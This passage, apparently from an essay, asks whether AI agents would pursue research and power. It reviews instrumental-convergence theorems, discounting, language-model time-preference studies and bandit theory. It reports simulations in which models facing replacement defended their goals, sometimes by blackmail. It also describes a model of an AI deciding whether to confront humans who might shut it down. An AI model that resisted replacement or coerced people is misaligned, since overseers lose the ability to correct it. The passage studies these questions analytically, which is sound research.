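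The discount factor matters for the best-known mathematical results on instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. They ask which moves would be best under most ways of assigning rewards to the states, and they measure an agent's power by how well it could do on average across many of these assignments.

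Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for every discount factor. In their main example, the agent can go left or right, and the right side contains a copy of everything on the left plus more options. Going right is then best for more reward assignments than going left. At a discount factor of 0, however, only the next reward counts, and if rewards are random the two directions are equally likely to be best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetries these results require are hard to satisfy.

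Turner and colleagues' broader theorem covers a discount factor of 1, where the agent cares only about its average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent tends to end up where it has more possible long-run outcomes. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward assignments favor staying alive over reaching the "game over" screen. Turner and colleagues also prove that a move that gains power at a discount factor of 1 still gains power at factors close enough to 1. They leave to future work whether such moves also tend to be optimal at those factors, and only conjecture that nearly patient agents tend to accumulate resources. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the theory to agents that do not choose optimally and shows how some incentives carry over from one discount rate to another.

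These theorems are about keeping options open and don't address research, but one could try to apply them by treating an invention as a way to reach more options. This is most promising at a discount factor of 1, because the agent then doesn't care how long the invention takes. It is much less promising at lower factors, because the results for every discount factor require the agent to reach the copied options just as soon as the originals, and research with a lag doesn't meet that condition. Even at a factor of 1, Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward assignments.

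### How patient are language models?

Since 2025, several groups have measured the time preferences of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, mostly by offering them imaginary money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, closely matched a hyperbolic curve, and larger models generally fit such a curve better than smaller ones. But the analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

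That may be a serious omission. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that in a similar test, the choices of most models, including several that reason before answering, had no orderly relation to the delay and the extra payment. Prompts also have a strong effect. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

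In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire about small sums of money and found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human subjects. These rates are still fairly high by the standards of research. If the models' hyperbolic curves are extended to five years, far beyond the delays in the questionnaire, a benefit keeps only about 11 to 25 percent of its value, compared with 78 percent at a constant rate of 5 percent a year. The rates were also unstable. Reasoning step by step made one small model less patient and a slightly larger one more patient.

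Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take deadlines into account. They offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and in some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. In those prompts, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of 30 models, only leading ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family got at least 95 percent right. Newer models may well do better. The researchers also shifted Qwen3-4B's preferences by altering its internal activity, which more than tripled the odds that it favored a long-term answer over a short-term one.

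It is hard to draw conclusions about research from this evidence. As Tannira and Bettencourt point out, someone who takes the money now may be discounting the future or may expect the later reward to be worth less. A language model might also be repeating what people tend to say about money, and its answers may have little to do with how it would plan a five-year engineering project as an agent.

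### AI systems that expect to be replaced

Developers replace AI models often, and a model that expects this should arguably be impatient if its replacement won't share its goal or use its invention. If such a model expects to last one year on average, the savings from the $6,000 project are worth about $20 to it. The project would have to save $890,000 a year to be worth starting. But if the next model pursues the same goal, replacement is no reason for impatience.

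Simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025), described in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), provide some indirect evidence on how models react to the prospect of replacement. In these simulations, a model could discover that another AI with different goals was about to replace it. In many cases the model acted to defend its original goal, sometimes by blackmail. This suggests that models can treat replacement by a rival as a threat to their goals, but the simulations did not test whether models would give up a slow project for a quick one.

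An agent may resist replacement because it is patient. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI system whose goals conflict with those of humans, who may shut it down. The system gains from confronting them only if its discount factor is above some threshold. Confrontation, like research, requires a sacrifice now for benefits later, so a system that cares little about the future has less reason to do either.

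## Goals that are limited in amount or place

An agent that wants 32 paperclips has a bounded goal, meaning one it can achieve in full. By the break-even rule, it has little reason to invent a better way of making paperclips. But the rule counts only the resources used in production. Bostrom argues that such an agent might still find uses for extra resources after making all 32, and if he is right, it might still find uses for science too. He makes a similar argument about an agent with a local goal, one that concerns only a limited region of space.

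### The paperclip maker that keeps checking

Bostrom makes the argument about paperclips in a footnote (note 18). Spelled out, it has four premises.

1. The agent cares only about whether it has made 32 paperclips that meet its specifications, and it always takes the action that makes success most likely.
2. It can never be completely sure that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, for example, or made one paperclip too short.
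3. With more resources, it can always reduce the remaining doubt a little, by running another batch of tests and correcting any mistake it finds.
4. Doing so has no relevant cost to the agent, and nothing else it could do has a higher expected utility.

The agent therefore keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests. Each batch of tests achieves much less than the one before, but the agent has no better option.

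The footnote is about resources. Extending its argument to research requires a further premise, because an agent can often remove doubt with existing methods. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and each batch of tests catches nine out of ten remaining mistakes. Three batches would reduce the chance to one in a million without any new technology. But this works only if the tests fail independently. If the agent measures every paperclip with the same faulty ruler, repeating the measurements won't reveal the fault. It would need a better way to measure length, which might require some physics. So the agent has reason to do science when its existing tests share a weakness that it can't otherwise get around.

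The third premise can also fail, because a test is useless if its result can't change what the agent does. If the agent has run out of wire and can't replace a bad paperclip, it gains nothing by finding one. Testing is also useless once the date set by a goal has passed. An agent that wants 32 paperclips on the table at noon on Friday has no reason to do anything at one o'clock, but it would have reason to keep guarding them if it wanted them to exist forever.

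### What the last fraction of a percent is worth

The fourth premise matters most. Suppose an agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, and already has a 99.9 percent chance of success. If research would raise this chance to 99.99 percent, it is worth 0.0009 to the agent. No invention could be worth more than 0.001, because even certain success would add only that much.

If an agent has no other use for its time and materials, even this tiny gain justifies using all of them on research, because the agent gives up nothing it cares about. The only drawbacks of the research are risk and delay.

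Say there is a probability q that the research itself ruins the goal, perhaps by starting a fire that destroys the paperclips. The agent should go ahead if

(1 − q) × 0.9999 > 0.999,

which means that q must be below about one in 1,100. If the research has only a one-in-ten chance of producing the improvement, the limit is about one in 11,000. Many large engineering projects are probably more dangerous than that to whatever is nearby. On the other hand, once the paperclips exist, the agent can afford to be shut down. It would lose only its chance to check them again.

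Delay matters if the agent does the research before it makes the paperclips. At a continuous discount rate of 5 percent, it should accept a delay of at most six and a half days for a gain this small. If it doesn't discount but faces a 20 percent hazard rate, the limit is less than two days. It can usually avoid the delay by making the paperclips with existing means and doing the research afterward.

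Now suppose the agent's goal counts each hour of work as a loss of one millionth. Even with this small penalty, 1,000 hours of research would lose 0.001, which is more than the 0.0009 it would gain, so the agent stops at 99.9 percent. It would have accepted up to 900 hours to reach 99.99 percent, but it would accept only 90 to go from there to 99.999 percent, and only 9 for the next step. Unless each step takes at most a tenth as long as the one before, the agent soon stops doing research.

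Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the cost being zero, or at least falling as fast as the benefits do. He states this condition but doesn't say how often it holds, though he gives a biological example of what can happen when it doesn't. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. When a capability takes a lot of resources to maintain and the goal no longer requires it, an agent may do better to give it up than to improve it.

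A second goal can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose the agent gives 99 percent of its concern to the paperclips and 1 percent to counting the sand on a small beach. If it could count a tenth of the sand in 1,000 hours, doing so would be worth 0.001, slightly more than spending those hours on paperclip research. But this limits the agent only if the second goal is modest too. An agent that wants 32 paperclips and, very slightly, as much counted sand as possible will turn to sand once the paperclips are nearly certain, and will then have the same reasons to invent as any agent with an unlimited goal.

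### Four agents with the same modest task

How modestly an agent acts depends at least as much on how it chooses as on how modest its goal is. Suppose an agent can make the paperclips in an hour with a 99.9 percent chance of success, or first do 1,000 hours (about six weeks) of risk-free research that raises the chance to 99.99 percent.

| Agent | How it chooses | Does it do the research? |
|---|---|---|
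| Maximizer | Highest chance of success | Yes |
| Satisficer | Any plan with at least a 99 percent chance | Perhaps, since both plans qualify |
| Agent with an effort penalty | Chance of success, minus one millionth per hour of work | No |
| Agent with a one-week deadline | Highest chance of success within the week | No, because the research would finish too late |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, trace satisficing agents, which carry out any plan above a certain threshold of utility, to a 1956 suggestion by the economist Herbert Simon. They doubt that such agents would be safe, because a sure way to pass the threshold is to build another powerful agent that pursues the same goal. If existing means are good enough, a satisficer has no reason to invent anything, but it also has no reason not to. If it considers simple plans first, it will probably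 make the paperclips and stop. If it picks at random among all the plans that pass, it might do almost anything. If its threshold is 99.95 percent, it has to do the research.

An effort penalty is more reliable for small tasks but can encourage research for large ones. If a task takes 10,000 hours with existing means and 1,000 hours of research would halve that, research reduces the total to 6,000 hours, so an agent penalized for effort should do the research. If the penalty covers only the agent's own work, the agent can also avoid it by inventing a machine to do the work.

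An agent in a hurry has the clearest reason to avoid research. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this system to develop advanced technology, because you would wait longer for your milk. This assumes that the development takes longer than the time it saves. If the trip takes thirty minutes, an invention that takes an hour to develop is useless, but one that takes a minute and saves five is worth developing.

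### An agent that cares about one planet

Bostrom also considers an agent whose final goals concern only a small region, such as its home planet. He argues that it would still have reason to collect resources from the rest of the universe.

1. Outside resources can improve what happens on the planet. The agent could build computers to work out better ways of using the planet's own resources, and it could build stronger and stronger defenses around it.
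2. Once self-reproducing probes exist, the agent can settle a large part of the observable universe for the one-off cost of building and launching a single successful probe.
3. The cost of getting further resources keeps falling after that.

The agent may therefore keep expanding indefinitely, even if each addition helps the planet much less than the one before.

The second premise assumes that the technology has already been invented. Bostrom accepts that agents without such efficient technology may often find that it isn't worth putting anything into getting more resources. An agent that must first invent the probe has to use the planet's own materials and energy, which may be what it cares about. Suppose the work uses up 1 percent of them. Outside help must then raise the value of the remaining 99 percent by a little over 1 percent. If the agent has been using the planet badly, better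 plans could easily do this. But if it already gets 99.5 percent of the greatest possible value out of the planet, even perfect plans can't make up for the loss.

Computers in other star systems would also be slow to consult. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so the agent would wait over eight years for a reply to any question it sent. Such distant computers could help with long calculations, but the agent would probably build computers at home or nearby first.

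Defense is the better argument if the agent is patient. Suppose the planet faces a one-in-a-million chance of destruction each year, and outside defenses would reduce this to one in ten million. The planet's expected lifetime would rise from one million years to ten million. For an agent that values all those years equally, this makes the planet's expected value ten times as high, which could justify an enormous research program. At a discount rate of 5 percent, however, the same improvement adds only about 0.002 percent to the planet's present value. Bostrom's example of a planetary agent is therefore most convincing if the agent's goal covers a small region of space but a very long time.

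### A formal model of useful resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turn arguments of this kind into theorems. They divide the universe into a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. It also divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the resources assigned to a region determine what the agent can do there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent picks the plan that maximizes its utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states.

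In this model, "resource" is a broad term that includes technology, which makes new actions possible. Suppose the agent cares only about making chairs in its workshop and is indifferent to a nearby forest. It can turn the trees into planks only if it has a saw. Similarly, it can't affect distant regions of space until it has the resources that represent spacecraft.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns any resources it uses and also produces something new. Cutting planks with an idle saw is a cheap lunch if the saw still works afterward. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

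The paper's Theorem 1 is fairly weak. If the agent is indifferent to the forest and has a "cheap lunch" there that doesn't interfere with an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes something from the forest, but the agent need not follow that plan. Theorem 2 adds the condition that the planks are useful. Suppose the agent can make at most ten chairs without the forest and fifteen with it. Since the forest's condition doesn't affect the agent's utility, every optimal plan takes something from the forest. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the forest a little. If it values the forest's condition at no more than three chairs, it will still cut, because ten chairs and an intact forest are worth at most thirteen chairs to it, and cutting yields fifteen.

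The theorems require that the agent have a use for the resources, and an agent with a bounded goal can run out of uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example in which regions consist of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible outside a certain region, to which it is indifferent. If there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns all or nearly all of that region. But if the region has 100 bits and there are only 32 zeros elsewhere, the agent can flip them all by burning 32 bits. It may burn the other 68, but it has no reason to. The paperclip maker differs from this agent only in that it can't be sure it has finished.

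The model also leaves out most of the drawbacks of research. Utility depends only on the final state, with no discounting and no penalty for effort. An agent that needs three million steps to develop a saw is therefore as well off as one that needs three, provided it ends up with the same chairs. The agent also knows what each action will do, so it acquires technology without discovering anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, and suggest that more realistic agents might have additional reasons to seek computing power and information.

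Research also doesn't fit the definition of a cheap lunch well. The term is meant to cover things that eventually give back the resources they use, such as solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make. But the formal definition requires every step to preserve the resources it uses, so a project that uses up iron now and recovers it later doesn't qualify unless the whole project is treated as a single step. The agent may still carry out such a project, because it always picks the best plan, but Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee that it will.

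So the theorems support the claim that an agent will get better technology if doing so requires giving up nothing it cares about and enables an outcome it likes more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their results will seem trivial to anyone who already found the argument obvious. They think the requirement of giving up nothing is easy to meet in practice, at least for energy, since each square meter of land on Earth gets around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or nearly 3 kilowatt-hours. For inventions, it has to be checked case by case.

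### Do random goals favor technology?

Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would do if we knew nothing about its goals. He represents a goal by giving every possible complete history of the world a score for how much the agent would like it. He draws the scores at random, independently of one another. Every history has the same expected score, and its actual score is as likely to fall above that average by any given amount as below it.

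Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, so developing better technology has no advantage over using what it already has. When there are three or more options, Gallow does find some biases. One counts against research, because it makes the agent more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible outcomes gets the average of many random scores, which is less often extreme than the single score of an act with a certain outcome. Suppose two options have certain outcomes, a research project has ten equally likely ones, and the scores follow a normal distribution. The research project is then the best option about 26 percent of the time, and each of the others about 37 percent.

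Gallow also finds a bias toward acts that allow more choices later. If an agent can take a prize today and end the game, or wait and choose among many later prizes, it will usually wait. This bias might favor research, but he finds no general bias toward technological innovation. He concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false.

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, one reader replied that none of his models included actions that put the agent in a better position for later. The reader proposed a world with a million time steps in which the agent can make small changes to its surroundings, or spend the first step improving its technology and make larger changes from then on. Although any two particular sequences of actions may well be equally likely to come out ahead, the relevant question is whether the best sequence begins with the improvement, and the reader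 thought that for most goals it would. Gallow answered that the bias toward more choices and the bias against uncertainty might work against each other, and that he didn't know which would be stronger.

A simpler version shows what they disagree about. An agent has 100 steps to get as close as possible to a target that is equally likely to be anywhere within 10 meters on either side. It can move up to 1 centimeter per step, for a total of at most 1 meter. Or it can spend one step on research and then move up to 10 centimeters per step, for a total of up to 9.9 meters. Research gets the agent closer to 90 percent of targets, and it can reach the rest either way. But if the research takes 90 of the 100 steps, the agent can again move at most 1 meter, so research no longer helps.

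This result depends on the agent liking nearby positions about equally and not caring how it gets to them. If every complete path had its own random score, unrelated to the scores of similar paths, a longer reach wouldn't help, because the best path would be equally likely to start with either first step as long as both left the same number of paths open. So the reply works if similar worlds have similar value to the agent, and Gallow's result holds if they don't. Another reader of the draft objected to the independence assumption for this reason. The assumption is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance, but it fits very few goals that anyone could describe. For example, an agent that wants paperclips would value two worlds equally if they differed only in the position of one grain of sand.

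Thorstad raises a related difficulty for the theorems of Turner and colleagues, in which agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leaves only one state. He suggests replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it does things like count sheep. If the network is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward assignments favor going to Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent would presumably see that these states are much alike and value them similarly, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it will choose. Likewise, a technology that opens a thousand new options is worth nothing to an agent that finds none of them better than what it has.

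### From useful to pursued

Tarsney does not make the independence assumption. He considers an agent more powerful if it can give different outcomes a wider range of probabilities. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it makes available everything the other does and more. Free information is such an option, as is a free invention that nobody else can use against the agent.

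But research takes time and materials that could have been used for other things, so it closes off some options while opening others. Tarsney notes that most real choices, if not all, involve trade-offs like this.

Tarsney uses an example that also applies to technology to show why nobody can rank all such options by power without knowing the agent's goals. An agent faces ten possible outcomes and can use one of two machines. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent and leaves the rest at about 8 percent each. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes should choose the first machine, which makes success certain instead of 92 percent likely. An agent that is happy with only one should choose the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance of success instead of 11 percent.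 Tarsney calls agents like these "easy to please" and "hard to please".

An agent that has nearly completed a bounded goal has little left to gain. If it has any reason to invent, it will want technology for detecting mistakes and preventing disasters, and both of Bostrom's limited agents spend their extra resources this way. Near-absolute power might tempt most agents, except, as Tarsney notes, those whose prospects are already very good. Even absolute power would add only 0.1 percentage points to the paperclip maker's chance of success, so it should not seek power if doing so carries more than a 0.1 percent risk of ruining the goal.

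Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue, but his example is about cost instead of scruples. He is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. People sometimes reply that such things would cost a superintelligence little. He objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's goals. This is right about effort and time, which an agent may or may not mind spending. It is less convincing about materials and the risk of failure, since a more capable agent should need less material for a given invention and be less likely to fail, whatever it wants.

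Thorstad adds that an agent might seek some power without seeking so much that it disempowers humanity, whereas arguments for catastrophe depend on the claim that it would seek that much. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that states may seek power without destroying every competitor, because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an agent might do a few weeks of research for a modest goal and never consider turning a planet into laboratories.

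Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined an AI system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible that gives tumors to every living person to run more trials. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, it refused and replied that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He takes this as a sign that language models understand what people want even when the stated goal is crude. The reply is only weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent with a laboratory, but it illustrates how a system's other concerns can rule out a research method that would serve its main goal.

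Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about agents whose goals come from training by counting possible goals. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at minus 100. Swapping the two numbers gives an equally possible set of values, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Similarly, AI developers don't choose goals at random. If they mostly train systems to finish particular tasks promptly and cheaply, many of those systems may have little reason to do research of their own, even if most possible goals would favor it.

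## Choosing between a known method and an untried one

An agent usually has several possible research projects, finds out how good each one is only by working on it, and can switch between them as results come in. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payout rates has to decide which to play next. The machine with the best record so far offers the most money now, but trying a less familiar one provides information, which may be worth more if it leads the gambler to a better machine to play from then on.

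Research planning was one of the theory's earliest uses. Peter Nash's 1973 Cambridge thesis was on how to allocate resources between research projects. The next year, John Gittins and D. M. Jones published a solution to the bandit problem in a paper on designing a series of experiments. Gittins set out the theory more fully in 1979. *A General Model for the Scheduling of Alternative Stochastic Jobs* (Fay and Glazebrook, 1989) uses a result of Nash's to study jobs that may fail, when only one of several alternatives has to succeed.

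The solution surprised people. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* retells a story about a well-known researcher who was asked how he would react to news that someone had solved the problem. He replied that it was not the kind of problem that could be solved. The obvious method is to work out the best choice for every combination of the projects' states, but ten projects with ten possible states each have 10 billion combinations.

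### The Gittins index

Gittins and Jones showed that the agent can instead give each project a number that depends on that project alone, and always work on the project with the highest number. This number is now called the Gittins index.

To calculate it, the agent considers different rules for when to stop working on the project. A rule can depend on the results so far but not on future ones. For each rule, the agent divides the expected discounted reward up to the stopping point by the expected discounted time. The index is the highest ratio that any rule achieves. If d is the discount factor, r_t the reward in period t, and τ the number of periods before the agent stops, then

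G = max over stopping rules of E[r_0 + d × r_1 + … + d^(τ−1) × r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + d + … + d^(τ−1)].

*Gittins' Index Theorem* (Singla, 2022) gives a small example without uncertainty. A project pays 1 in the first period, 10 in the second, 1 in each of the next two, and then nothing. The discount factor is one-half. Stopping after one period gives a ratio of discounted payments to discounted time of 1. Stopping after two gives (1 + 5) / (1 + 0.5) = 4, and stopping after three gives about 3.6. The index is the highest ratio, 4, even though the first payment is only 1.

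The index is also the fixed payment per period that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment and starting the project. Suppose the agent could receive 4 every period instead of working on this project. Over two periods, the payment is worth 4 + 2 = 6 today, the same as the project. The agent should take a higher payment from the start, but if the payment were lower, it should begin the project and switch to the payment later.

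By the Gittins index theorem, an agent maximizes its expected discounted reward by always working on the project with the highest index. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, list the features this result depends on: the agent works on one project at a time, the other projects stay unchanged, and the reward depends only on the current state of the project it is working on. The projects must also be independent, and the agent must discount at a constant rate with no deadline.

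### Why the highest index wins

Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, gave a short proof that can be followed without algebra. In it, a gambler pays a charge for each period of work on a project. The charge starts at the project's index, so the gambler can just break even by stopping at the best time. If bad results push the index below the charge, the gambler would rather quit, so the charge is lowered to the new index, which makes it just worth continuing. If the results are good, the charge stays the same, so a project's charge never rises.

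Because the gambler cannot expect a profit on any single project, the gambler cannot expect one from switching between projects. The expected discounted rewards therefore never exceed the expected discounted charges, whatever the order of work.

The order in which the gambler pays the charges affects their discounted total, because earlier payments count for more. In an example of Weber's, the successive charges are 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 for one project and 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2 for another. The discounted total is greatest if the gambler pays the largest charges first: 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7 and so on. Always choosing the project with the highest index produces this order.

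A gambler who follows this rule also breaks even, because he never leaves a project while its index is above its charge. His rewards therefore equal the largest possible total of charges, and no other order can earn more. Removing the imaginary charges doesn't change the rewards, so the same order is best for an agent that pays nothing.

### Giving up five years of profit

Kesselheim, in *Gittins Index Theorem*, asks when a firm with a good product should invest in research. The firm makes a profit of 10 a year. It can spend all its profits for five years on research that has an even chance of raising its annual profit to 11 from then on. If the research fails, the firm goes back to making 10 a year.

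The firm's average profit after the research would be 10.5 a year, so the research is worthwhile if

d^5 × 10.5 > 10.

This means d must be above (10/10.5)^(1/5), or about 0.990, a discount rate of just under 1 percent a year. At the UK government's 3.5 percent, success would have to raise profits to about 13.75 for the research to be worthwhile. Even a firm that doesn't discount gives up 50 in profit for an average gain of 0.5 a year, so it must stay in business for more than 105 years from the start of the research to come out ahead.

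The Gittins index measures the merits of the research separately from those of the existing product. For the research project, the index is 5.5 × d^5 / (1 − 0.5 × d^5).

| Yearly discount factor | Discount rate | Index of the research project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 11.1% | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 9.97 |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | 10.5 |

A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 should do the research only if its existing product earns less than 6.9 a year. The same invention can therefore be worth pursuing for a struggling firm but not for a successful one, because an agent that already has an excellent method gives up more while it does research and gains less if the research succeeds.

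Being able to stop early also helps. If the firm could tell after one year whether the research would fail, a failure would cost it only one year's profit. It should then accept the project at any discount rate up to about 1.6 percent. This limit is still low because a successful project would cost five years of profit for a 10 percent improvement.

### How much an untested option is worth

The research project in this example has known odds, but in other cases the agent has no idea how well a new method works. Suppose a doctor has a new drug that either cures a patient or doesn't, and considers every cure rate between 0 and 100 percent equally likely (a uniform prior). The drug's expected cure rate is 50 percent, but its index is higher because the doctor can keep using the drug if it works well and drop it if it doesn't.

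How much higher the index is depends on the discount factor. In Gittins's published tables, the index of an untested option of this kind is 0.559 at a discount factor of 0.5, 0.703 at 0.9, and 0.870 at 0.99. At a factor of 0.9, the doctor should try the new drug before an established one known to cure 70 percent of patients, and at 0.99, before one known to cure 86 percent. Chakravorty and Mahajan cite a proof that the index never falls as the discount factor rises, so a more patient agent has at least as much reason to try something new.

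The discount factor here applies to each trial, not each year. An agent that discounts at 5 percent a year and runs one trial a week has a factor of about 0.999 per trial. If each trial takes five years, the factor is only 0.78. The same agent should therefore be very willing to try new things when trials are quick, and much less willing when they are slow.

Early results change the index substantially. At a discount factor of 0.9, one cure raises the new drug's index from 0.703 to 0.800, and one failure lowers it to 0.500. The index also favors options with shorter records. In Weber's table, a drug that has cured one patient out of three has an index of 0.5163, while one that has cured five out of eleven has an index of 0.5156. The doctor should use the first drug next, even though its expected cure rate is 40 percent and the other's is 46 percent.

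### Trying the long shot first

Research often produces several candidate technologies, and the agent will use only the best one. Weitzman (1979) solved this version of the problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, describing the candidates as closed boxes. Opening a box reveals a prize but costs money and perhaps time. The agent can open boxes in any order, stop whenever it likes, and keep the best prize.

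In his example, a research department wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two technologies, alpha and omega. The interest rate is 10 percent per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise nothing |
| Value if the department can develop only this one | 55.5 | 19.7 |
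| Value of the best plan that starts with this one | 55.9 | 56.3 |

The department should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker, less risky and better on average. The reason is easiest to see without discounting, when the department will want to try both technologies unless it gets omega's large prize first. If it starts with alpha, it will pay for both whatever happens, and the plan is worth 75. Starting with omega gives it a one-in-five chance of skipping alpha and saving 15, which adds 3 on average and makes the plan worth 78.

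Weitzman's rule gives each project a reservation price, the guaranteed prize at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the prize and stopping, and developing the project with that prize as a fallback. The agent should develop the project with the highest reservation price first, and stop once it has something better than the reservation price of every remaining project. Without discounting, a project that costs c and yields R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation price of R − c/p. For omega this is 240 − 20/0.2 = 140. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives 70 for alpha, and points out that the reservation price is a special case of the Gittins index.

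At 10 percent interest, the reservation prices drop to 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha. If the department already had a method that saved 60, it should develop neither. At 11 percent, alpha has the higher price, 54.8 to 54.1, because omega takes longer, which suggests that slow projects with a low chance of success mostly suit patient agents.

Bad outcomes don't affect the order as long as they stay below the project's reservation price. At 10 percent interest, alpha's reservation price would still be 55.8 if its lower saving were zero instead of 55. The agent can use something else if a project disappoints, so the order depends on the chance of a result good enough to end the search. Weitzman concludes that projects with a low chance of a high payoff should often come early, even if they are less likely to provide the technology the agent ends up using.

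This assumes that a failed project wastes only time and money. Weitzman notes that the discount factor can also represent the chance that a project causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and destroys all the prizes. Omega's discount factor over its two periods is 0.83, so the calculation would be the same if omega took no time but had a 17 percent chance of such an accident. A long shot that could cause such an accident may therefore belong at the end of the list.

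### Deadlines, switching costs and related projects

Weber's proof works because each project's sequence of charges is fixed, no matter when the agent works on the project. In many real research programs, the sequence depends on when the agent does the work.

A deadline can favor the known method because information loses its value as time runs out, even for a project that the agent hasn't touched. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount future rewards can try an option with a uniform prior or use a method with a known success rate. With three tries left, it should start with the untested option if the known method works less than 59 percent of the time. The threshold falls to 56 percent with two tries left and 50 percent with one, because there is no later try in which to use what it learns from the last one. Niño-Mora, in *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed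 Bandit Problem*, calculates an index that depends on the time remaining and approaches the Gittins index as that time increases. Following it isn't always optimal, but the exact solution is impractical for large problems, and Niño-Mora's preliminary tests suggest that the loss is fairly small.

A deadline can also reverse Weitzman's order. If the research department has time for only one project, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 on its own, compared with 19.7 for omega.

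Switching costs cause a different problem. If a laboratory has to retrain its staff whenever it changes projects, the reward from a project depends on what the laboratory did before. An agent that always chose the project with the highest index might switch back and forth between two almost equally good projects and lose more on retraining than it gained by switching.

Projects may also change while nobody is working on them, because researchers forget skills, materials decay, and other people make discoveries. Mathematicians call such projects "restless" bandits, and *Multi-armed restless bandits, index policies, and dynamic priority allocation* (Niño-Mora, 2010) introduces index rules for them. Spending that the agent can't undo, such as the cost of a specialized factory, raises the separate question of when to commit.

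Related projects are probably the most important exception for research. Suppose a full-scale project costs 20 and has a 30 percent chance of producing something worth 60, so it loses 2 on average. A pilot study that costs 2 would show whether the project will succeed, but would produce nothing else useful. An agent that judged each project separately would reject both. If it instead ran the pilot first and started the full project only when the pilot showed it would succeed, it would gain 0.3 × (60 − 20) − 2 = 10 on average. Much basic science resembles this pilot, since its main benefit is to show which other projects are worth doing. Weitzman thought it plausible that an agent should favor projects whose results are informative about others, but found it hard to turn this into a simple rule.

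Beyhaghi and Cai describe later results that confirm the difficulty. When prizes can be related in any way, even getting close to the best search plan can take an impractical amount of data or computation. But versions of Weitzman's rule still work for independent projects with several stages, where the agent can abandon a project after any stage. They also work when some projects can begin only after a particular earlier one, as long as these dependencies form a tree.

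### Settling for the worse option

Even when all the conditions of the theorem hold, an optimal agent may never find the best technology. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has a method that works 55 percent of the time and a new one it knows nothing about. The new method's index is 0.703, so the agent tries it. If the first try fails, the index drops to 0.500 and the agent goes back to the old method. It never returns to the new one, because it learns nothing more about it. If the new method works 80 percent of the time, there is at least a 20 percent chance that the agent abandons it.

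This is the right decision given what the agent knows, because another try isn't worth the expected loss. A more patient agent would try the new method more times, but Chakravorty and Mahajan report that an agent following the index always has some chance of settling permanently on a worse option. Korda (2011), in *Learning in three classic bandit strategies*, studied how fast this chance goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

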